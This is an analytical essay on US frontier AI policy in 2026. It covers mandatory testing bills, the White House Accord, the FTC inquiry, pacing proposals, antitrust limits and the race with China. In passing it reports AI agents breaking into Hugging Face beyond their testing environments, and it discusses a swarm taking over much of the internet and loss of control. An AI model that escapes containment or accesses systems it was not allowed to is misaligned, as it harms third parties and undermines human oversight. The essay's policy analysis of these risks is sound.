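In 2025 Anthropic supported state laws, such as California's SB 53, that make developers disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought disclosure was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models with aircraft and proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's. A government agency or government-authorised private testers would check models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could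 block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days after he published the essay, Lutnick's export control letter took Anthropic's newest models offline without a hearing or a stated reason.

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the proposal would now also let the government block a model's training or its use inside the company. This power would apply in the months before release, which the review under Executive Order 14409 does not cover.

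*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the essay was poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics thought it too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who is working with Senator Bernie Sanders on a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, replied that "laws are better" than blog posts.

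Meta and Nvidia have resisted much milder rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly lobbied against the May draft of Trump's order, under which testing was voluntary. In 2025, Meta also refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which it called an overreach. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that separate state rules would bring the industry to a halt, but has said he would accept a single federal standard. Both companies have commercial reasons for their views. Meta has published the weights of many of its models and could not withdraw them if a regulator reversed a release. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train more models. They can also fairly argue that regulators know less than engineers about a technology that changes every few weeks.

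### The bills in Congress

The most developed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released on June 4. It would apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). These companies would have to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits (Obernolte and Trahan, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Bloomberg Government).

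IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says some of the draft's fines would be $1 million to $3 million, similar to those in state laws. A $3 million fine would be 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the largest, so the fines alone might not deter a company in a hurry.

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier provisions into a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These organisations would judge whether a developer's safety procedures, if followed, would reduce catastrophic risk. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, likes that it leaves detailed technical standards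 out of the law, where they would soon be outdated.

The table compares the bill with the two companies' June proposals.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | CAISI | A government agency or authorised private testers | Independent organisations licensed by Commerce |
| Main subject of the assessment | Each of the most capable models, before release | Each model above a computing threshold | The developer's safety procedures |
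| Power to stop a developer | None | The government can block or reverse a release | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and says it has been "under deliberation" since its introduction.

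Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through a testing programme at the Energy Department, and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part. The department already has secure computers and staff cleared to handle nuclear secrets, which CAISI largely lacks. The Senate has not passed the bill, though an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), by a member of a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, still counted it among the main proposals in August.

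Congress passes a defence authorisation bill almost every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. The AI provisions in the current versions are narrow. The House version would extend the law on sharing information about cyber threats to 2035, and the Senate committee's version would keep lethal force under human authority. Neither provision would require developers to submit commercial models for testing. All of these bills expire on January 3, 2027, if Congress has not passed them by then.

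### How far mandatory testing could get

Mandatory testing needs a statute, because the president cannot impose a general duty on developers by order. LawAI, an AI law research institute, argues that Congress should act soon because officials now rely on older powers that do not suit frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. A bill would need six Republican votes in the new Senate, and Hawley's would be an obvious one. WLRN reports that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz to revive an AI safety bill. In a survey cited by Hendrix, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Six votes for some kind of law therefore seem possible, although a senator who supports disclosure may not support a power to block models.

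The testing agency would then need staff. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the centre's reported budget, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release an untested model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the public would bear the risk of a slow agency. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that shares its title with OpenAI's plan, concludes that the testing requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to finish its tests. An administration that disliked the law could keep CAISI small and let the deadlines pass. If developers instead had to wait for the test result before releasing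 a model, as aircraft makers do before putting an aircraft into service, the delay would harm developers, and officials could hold up a company they disliked by working slowly. Congress could reduce both problems by letting CAISI extend its deadline once, for a stated reason that a court could review.

Khan also points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop those measurements with the companies CAISI is meant to assess.

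Secrecy is a separate problem, because companies need to know when a law applies to them, but some of the best tests are classified. Anthropic's plan uses a public threshold that companies can check without a security clearance. It would cover a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations if the developer earned more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). These numbers are only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained for hacking could be more dangerous than a large one trained to write advertisements.

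A developer whose model passes the public threshold and then fails a classified test of its hacking ability needs some way to dispute the result. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a case about a Chinese-owned company's wind farms near a Navy site, the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. Congress could require the same for AI, let lawyers with clearances see more of the evidence, and have a judge read the secret results in private. The developer might still not learn exactly which answers its model had given, but it would have much more protection than Anthropic had in June.

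Developers could also challenge the law as a restriction on free speech. The answer depends on what the government requires:

- **Submitting a model for tests** looks most like an ordinary safety inspection, so a speech claim against it would probably be weak.
- **Publishing the results** raises a harder question. Courts often let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its assessment of a "severe risk" is likewise an opinion.
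- **Blocking a release** carries the most legal risk if courts decide that a model or its answers count as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. A testing law with short deadlines and prompt review by a judge would be easier to defend.

OpenAI's plan is therefore more exposed on publication and Anthropic's on blocking. Neither problem looks fatal if Congress drafts the law with care.

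Finally, Trump would have to sign it. In its policy framework of March 2026, his administration told Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to IAPP. On September 14, Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of inaction.

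Trump seems to be the most likely obstacle to mandatory testing. Careful drafting can address the secrecy and speech problems, and money can address much of the staffing problem, but Democrats could not override a veto without many Republican votes in both chambers. Trump's opposition may not be final, since he signed the June order 12 days after abandoning a similar draft. Even if he accepted mandatory testing, OpenAI would have Congress wait until CAISI was ready, and developers would keep releasing models in the meantime.

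### Replacing state law

Companies that accept federal rules often want them to pre-empt, or replace, state rules. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states test ideas, Congress adopts the best of them, and the federal law then displaces state rules on the same dangers. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, made the same case for OpenAI in July, citing laws in California, New York and Illinois. A single standard would save companies from meeting several sets of definitions and deadlines.

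Pre-emption, unlike mandatory testing, has Trump's support. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law. Pre-emption requires an act of Congress, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Amodei had called a ten-year ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update.

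The Obernolte-Trahan draft is narrower. For three years it would stop states from specifically regulating how companies develop models, but states could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. States could not make developers test models before release (Insurance Journal, 2026). Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, criticised the pre-emption provision. Several House Democrats said the draft could not be the basis for productive talks.

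Timing is a serious weakness of OpenAI's plan. Pre-emption can take effect on the day a law passes, while federal tests may take years to build. If Congress cancelled the state laws in July 2027 and CAISI was not ready until January 2029, developers would face neither set of rules for 18 months. Khan notes that SB 53 is already in force, with its own definitions and penalties, so the public would lose protection that exists now. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working. Companies would wait longer for a single standard, but they would have a reason to help CAISI get ready.

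Testing and pre-emption may be more likely to pass together than separately. Many Democrats want enforceable safety rules but dislike pre-emption, and Trump's position is the reverse. LawAI reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support pre-emption, and that the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos helped to persuade Trahan. Their June draft is an example of what a bargain could look like, but it is not yet clear that party leaders or the White House would accept one.

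### Protection from lawsuits

A company might also want the law to protect it from lawsuits if it passes a government test. OpenAI wrote that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors", although a law could satisfy that principle and still protect a developer in some cases. Khan considers liability the backstop for the whole plan because it would give companies a reason to take their other duties seriously. She criticises OpenAI for covering liability in a single principle.

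Congress has limited liability for security reasons before. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits what sellers of anti-terrorism technologies may owe after an attack if the Department of Homeland Security has approved the technology. Courts also protect some military contractors. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer was not liable for a design flaw if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company had warned of dangers it knew about. A developer could try that defence for a model built to the Pentagon's instructions, but it would not apply to a commercial chatbot.

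Secrecy would make a wider protection unfair to victims. If a hospital sued a developer after a cyberattack, the most useful evidence might be a classified test that showed the danger months earlier. The government could refuse to release it, and the developer could still tell the court that its model had passed. The protection would also depend on good tests, and CAISI lacks the staff and methods for them.

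Trump might well sign such a protection into law, but it would have trouble passing the Senate. In 2025, Hawley and Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would do the opposite and let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law.

### What the companies promised in the White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each company promised to:

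- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to see that problems get fixed;
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them too;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That last promise directly addresses the summer's incidents.

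The companies also agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. But the accord names no government auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company chooses its own auditor. The accord sets no penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding". It does not mention blocking a release, and the companies did not promise to publish the auditors' findings.

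For two months the accord had no public timetable. On December 3, members of the Super Intelligence Force and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA took from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
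| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The order of these steps is awkward, because an auditor hired in December may have no agreed minimum standards to check against until the end of January. The board committees may also meet before the standards take effect, so their first review can cover plans but very little performance. January 31 is the day before the task force's report to Trump is due, if the 120 days run from his announcement. The task force could tell him whether the companies had met their deadlines, but probably not whether the controls worked.

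### The dispute over self-policing

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. His argument is partly economic, as he believes strict rules would destroy the companies responsible for the data centre investment that has supported growth and the stock market.

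Voluntary standards can also change faster than regulations. To revise a rule, an agency usually has to propose the change, take comments and give reasons, while six companies can change a testing method at their next meeting. The companies already employ the people who understand the models, and customers may avoid a developer whose agents break into other companies. The accord's signers left room for a later law, agreeing that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps".

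*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that the race between developers drives them to make unsafe decisions, and that the American people bear the consequences. He wants strong liability and regulation, and changes to the race itself.

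Amodei, one of the signers, agrees with much of this. He wrote in November that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because a single company that breaks its promises can put the public at risk. If each of the six companies had a 95% chance of keeping its promises for a year (an invented figure), and their choices were independent, the chance that at least one would break them would be about 26%.

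The accord is still better than nothing. AP notes that the companies were already taking some of its steps, or had promised to, so it will make the most difference at the companies that had done the least. A board committee that receives a written warning will also find it harder to claim later that it did not know. The accord's main weakness is that a company can choose a lenient auditor, keep the report private and face no penalty under the accord. The administration could partly fix this without Congress by buying models only from companies that publish a summary of their audits. OpenAI's June plan would similarly bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation.

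### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The investigation is the clearest test of Trump's claim that existing law is enough. No charges or settlement appear to have become public by early December.

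The FTC relies mainly on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a company misleads customers about something that matters to them. If a developer told business customers that it tested its agents in sealed environments when it knew that the environments leaked, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case.

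A promise in the White House Accord could have the same effect. The accord has no penalty of its own, but a company that falsely tells the public it has an independent auditor may be deceiving its customers. The FTC would find vague wording much harder to enforce. "Robust" controls could mean almost anything, and saying that a company "aims to" hold a meeting does not commit it to holding one.

The FTC can treat a practice as unfair even if the company made no false statement. It has to show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court accepted that a hotel chain's poor data security could be unfair after hackers stole its customers' card details. The FTC could argue that a developer with poor containment is similarly careless.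 But Wyndham failed to protect its own customers, while OpenAI's agents broke into another company, so the FTC would have to identify the consumers whom the break-in hurt.

The FTC cannot approve models before release, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. Its independence is also in doubt. Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is negotiating with the companies his staff are investigating.

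A settlement could nevertheless give the government more power over a developer than the accord does. Facebook, now Meta, settled with the FTC in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of breaking that settlement. The 2019 order also required the company to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and submit to regular outside assessments. The AI companies have promised Trump a similar committee and similar assessments, but a company that neglected them under an FTC order could face large fines.

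## Company proposals to slow development

Mandatory tests would make developers check each model but would not necessarily give the public more time to prepare for the next one. During 2026, people at the leading companies began to ask for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. A company can slow its own work, but it probably needs the government's help to agree on limits with its competitors, and only governments can negotiate limits with China.

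### The July letter and Amodei's three steps

The companies were already divided in early June over who should decide how fast AI develops. Anthropic wanted governments and companies to be able to slow or temporarily stop AI development if they needed to, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI had argued a day earlier that no single lab, company or interest group should set the pace.

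On July 28, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development (the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

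The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. That wording probably helped attract signatures, because it allowed support both from people who wanted to slow down immediately and from people who wanted only a way to slow down in an emergency. More than 1,200 employees had signed by July 30, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

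Anthropic's chief executive went further on September 12, giving two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was recursive self-improvement, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was his fear that a more capable version of the swarm that broke into Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

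He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination in democracies.** Frontier developers agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

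For the second step, companies could agree on checkpoints. If a model could break into well-protected systems at a certain success rate, for example, its developer would have to pass specified safety tests before training it further. Companies could also limit computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

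Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Financial Express reports in *'We must slow the pace'* that Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote only that Amodei was right and did not commit xAI to any action.

### What one company can do

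Anthropic has since delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants at least six weeks to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. If the improvements are not good enough in January, it plans to wait longer.

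Anthropic is also testing a 14-day hold after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the hold, its researchers may not use the model to make the next generation more capable, but they may use it for security and safety research once they have judged it safe for internal use. Amodei wants a law to require a hold of about 60 to 90 days. That could be longer than the 49 days that typically separated frontier releases in early 2026, so a company might have to build its next model mostly with the help of an older one.

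OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, after the Hugging Face break-in, Holland & Knight report. By late November, both companies had released newer models. These pauses show that a company can survive stopping work for a while, but not that it could survive falling a year behind.

**Bringing in evaluators** is the easiest step for a company to take alone, because it only has to give them access. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside large American banks. The comparison overstates the AI evaluators' power, since bank supervisors have legal powers and an AI company can set the terms of a voluntary arrangement. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

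Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to please Anthropic. The article also objects to METR, a non-profit that tests models, because of its ties to a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A public agency could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all developers.

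**A measure of progress** would help companies tell whether anyone had slowed down. In November, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time. It asked other developers to do the same and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing development, according to Zvi.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, treated here as a word. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, the model's perplexity is exp(−average of ln *p*). A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. If a later model gives it 1 in 8, perplexity falls to 8. Companies could agree to limit how much perplexity falls each year.

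Calculating perplexity takes little compute, and the result is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and divides it up in the same way. But perplexity captures little of the effect of reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks such as hacking. A company could also make its progress look slower by reporting the score of an earlier version. Embedded evaluators could catch that, so the measure would be much more useful alongside the first step of Amodei's plan.

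| Step | Who can take it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delay training or a release | One company | Competitors may overtake it |
| Admit outside evaluators | One company | Trade secrets, and who chooses and pays the evaluators |
| Publish a measure of progress | One company | Others may not publish, or may use different data |
| Set common safety tests | Several companies, with legal care | The tests must not become a cover for limiting competition |
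| Agree limits on training or releases | Several companies with legal protection, or Congress by statute | Antitrust law |
| Agree limits with China | Governments | Mistrust and verification |

### Why an agreement between competitors may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't cover decisions a company makes on its own. Anthropic broke no antitrust rule by delaying its own model, and OpenAI could read the announcement and independently decide to wait as well. If Amodei and Altman promised each other that neither company would start training before March, that would be an agreement between competitors.

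A court would then decide whether the agreement is illegal "per se" or should be judged under the "rule of reason". Under the rule of reason, which applies to most agreements, the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. It doesn't weigh the benefits of agreements that are illegal per se, such as price fixing. According to Holland & Knight, a plain agreement between competitors to restrict output is also illegal per se. A promise to train fewer or weaker models looks like a restriction on output, because customers would get less capable products, or get them later.

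Safety is a weak antitrust defence for an agreement between companies simply to limit output. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price when bidding for work, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public, because Congress had already decided that question. An argument that competition makes AI companies reckless could fail for the same reason.

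A safety purpose can help defend an agreement under antitrust law if the agreement does something other than suppress competition. Companies often write shared standards for products such as electrical equipment, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to them. Developers could argue that a common containment test lets customers trust AI agents, and that each company still decides what to build and when. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes a promise to slow down together from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

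The checkpoints fall between these cases. A rule that no one may release a model until it passes a containment test is mostly a safety standard, even if it delays some releases. A rule that no one may train with more than a certain amount of computing power is much closer to a limit on output. The developers could argue that no test is yet good enough to replace the limit, but they would be taking a large risk. A company convicted of breaking section 1 can be fined up to $100 million, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can also sue for three times their losses.

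Support from officials does not remove this risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices said that government employees had known of their plan. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval would not have protected the oil companies without authority from Congress. By the same reasoning, the White House Accord, in which the AI companies agreed to meet and set common standards, would not protect them if they used those meetings to limit training.

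Competitors may, however, lobby together for a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government since 1961, so the companies can ask Congress to limit the pace of development, even though agreeing on a limit among themselves would be legally risky.

### What legal protection could look like

The government could protect a pacing agreement in several ways, which differ in who could still sue.

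| Route | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement | The department can change its mind, and customers and states can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Courts apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that give notice can limit damages to actual losses | It does not clearly cover a limit on training or releases |
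| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including under similar state laws | The president must approve the agreement, and companies must follow its terms |
| New statute | Congress can exempt an agreement or set the limit itself | It needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature |

A business review letter suits shared safety tests, where the legal risk is modest. The Justice Department would examine the plan before the companies acted, and others could see from the published letter what the department had accepted. The letter would be a poor basis for a joint limit on training, because a customer could still sue over a delayed model.

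Section 708 is much stronger and is still in force. The president would first have to find that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to national defence. Officials would then develop an agreement with the companies, oversee their meetings and keep records. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

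A slowdown would be an unusual use of a law written to help industry produce what the country needs for defence. The justification would be that companies have to hold back some models while defenders repair the systems those models could attack. Trump has dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe, so he may not want to make the finding the law requires, but he could base it on cyberattacks, which his June order already treats as a national security danger. The attorney general would also have to consult FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, whose agency is investigating some of the companies that want to cooperate.

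No serving official appears to have publicly offered any of this protection by early December. The most prominent response from Trump's circle came from David Sacks, who later joined the Super Intelligence Force as an outside participant. He told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

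Sacks has a point about the companies' interests. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down together, each could save money on training without losing customers to the other, and their customers would wait longer for better products. Small companies would also struggle to pay for compulsory audits. But a limit on only the most powerful models would slow the leading companies first. According to Townhall, Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a six-month halt on the most powerful models would give Meta time to catch up. Whether a slowdown protects the largest companies depends on which models the rules cover and who pays for the audits.

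A statutory limit would avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than keeping a promise to a competitor. It would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. Amodei, quoted in The American Conservative, calls regulation the "most effective method of pacing" for that reason. He supports pursuing voluntary standards in parallel because legislation is slow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

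### Whether slowing down would help China

Officials' main objection to a slowdown is that China would keep developing AI. Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If they are right, even a small chance of losing the race could outweigh a large gain in safety.

The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute that models this choice as a two-player race. The result depends on the size of the lead, the value of winning, the harm from losing control of AI and how sure the countries are that there is a prize to win. In some cases both countries pause, and in others both race or the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In still other cases, each country would pause if it could trust the other.

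Trump's officials fear that last outcome. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips does not have the same effect. A mathematical model cannot show how Beijing would behave, but this one suggests that intelligence on how seriously Chinese leaders take loss of control would be as useful to American officials as a count of Chinese chips.

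**The size of the lead.** Estimates of the American lead depend on the test. Zvi wrote on November 19 that the research firm Artificial Analysis showed a very large gap between closed and open models, and that no open model had yet matched Anthropic's Fable class. The first Fable model came out on June 9, so open models would be more than five months behind. Many of the best open models are Chinese. On some dangerous tasks the gap is much smaller. In Anthropic's June tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5.

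Official evidence is scarce. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

If the American lead is five months and China does not slow down, a six-week delay by every American developer would shrink the lead to about three and a half months. Working at half speed for a year would put China a month ahead, because American developers would make six months' progress while their Chinese competitors made twelve. These estimates probably overstate China's gains, since Chinese developers that learn by distilling American models would have fewer new ones to copy. Still, the current lead seems large enough for a short delay but too small for the one or two years that Amodei hopes to gain, unless something also slows China.

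Anthropic's most immediate competitors are American. In the same November comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored three points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four higher than Google's Gemini Neon on the Artificial Analysis index. A company that paused alone would probably lose customers to another American developer long before a Chinese one overtook it. Washington could solve that part of the problem with a federal limit that binds all three companies.

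Amodei wants to widen the US lead over China while American companies slow down. He supports tighter controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, stronger protection against theft, and measures against distillation. Zvi identifies three chip control bills that he backs. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would have less computing power for training and experiments, although they could keep using the chips they already have.

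Export controls work only if the government maintains them. In December 2025, Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. It is unclear how many chips those customers have received. The administration argues that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be true, but the chips also add to China's computing power, so an official who approves the sales cannot consistently reject every proposed slowdown on the ground that it might help China.

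Smuggling could also greatly reduce the American lead. Zvi repeats an unproven allegation that companies smuggled billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into China, but he doesn't break the total down by type of chip. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $3 billion would buy 100,000 chips, enough for a very large training cluster. If smuggling happened on that scale, better enforcement might protect the lead more than avoiding a six-week delay would.

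**Verification.** An agreement with China would also need a way to catch cheating. The New Indian Express compares the problem with nuclear arms control. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but not underground, where they were harder to detect. Later treaties limited missiles, which countries could count using satellites. Amodei has cited those treaties as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions.

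Governments could count large data centres, estimate their electricity use and track chip sales. These checks would show roughly how much computing power a country had, but inspectors would need access to the machines to learn how the country used it. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep occasional snapshots of a model during training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. Both countries would have to trust the hardware and let foreigners examine some of their most valuable secrets, and the inspections could still miss a hidden data centre.

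A limit inside the United States would be much easier to check than one in China, because evaluators could read the logs and interview the engineers. The difficulty of verification is therefore a strong objection to relying on a Chinese promise to pause, but a weak one to a short American delay that the country could tolerate even if China did nothing.

### The channel with Beijing

The US and Chinese governments had little experience of discussing AI with each other. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first dialogue on AI, and later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the 2026 talks. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of US administration.

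Trump and Xi took up the subject again at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result, but the US at first issued no matching statement. Asia Society argues that neither government has an office that both understands frontier models and can make commitments about them. Bessent leads the trade talks that led to the dialogue, but his staff is small and Treasury has little background in AI. CAISI's staff understand the models but cannot bind anyone. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

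After Xi's state visit in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name it said both sides had agreed to. According to Reuters, Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but China's statement on September 26 called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names may only reflect Trump's preference for "super intelligence", though they also allow each side to describe a different agenda.

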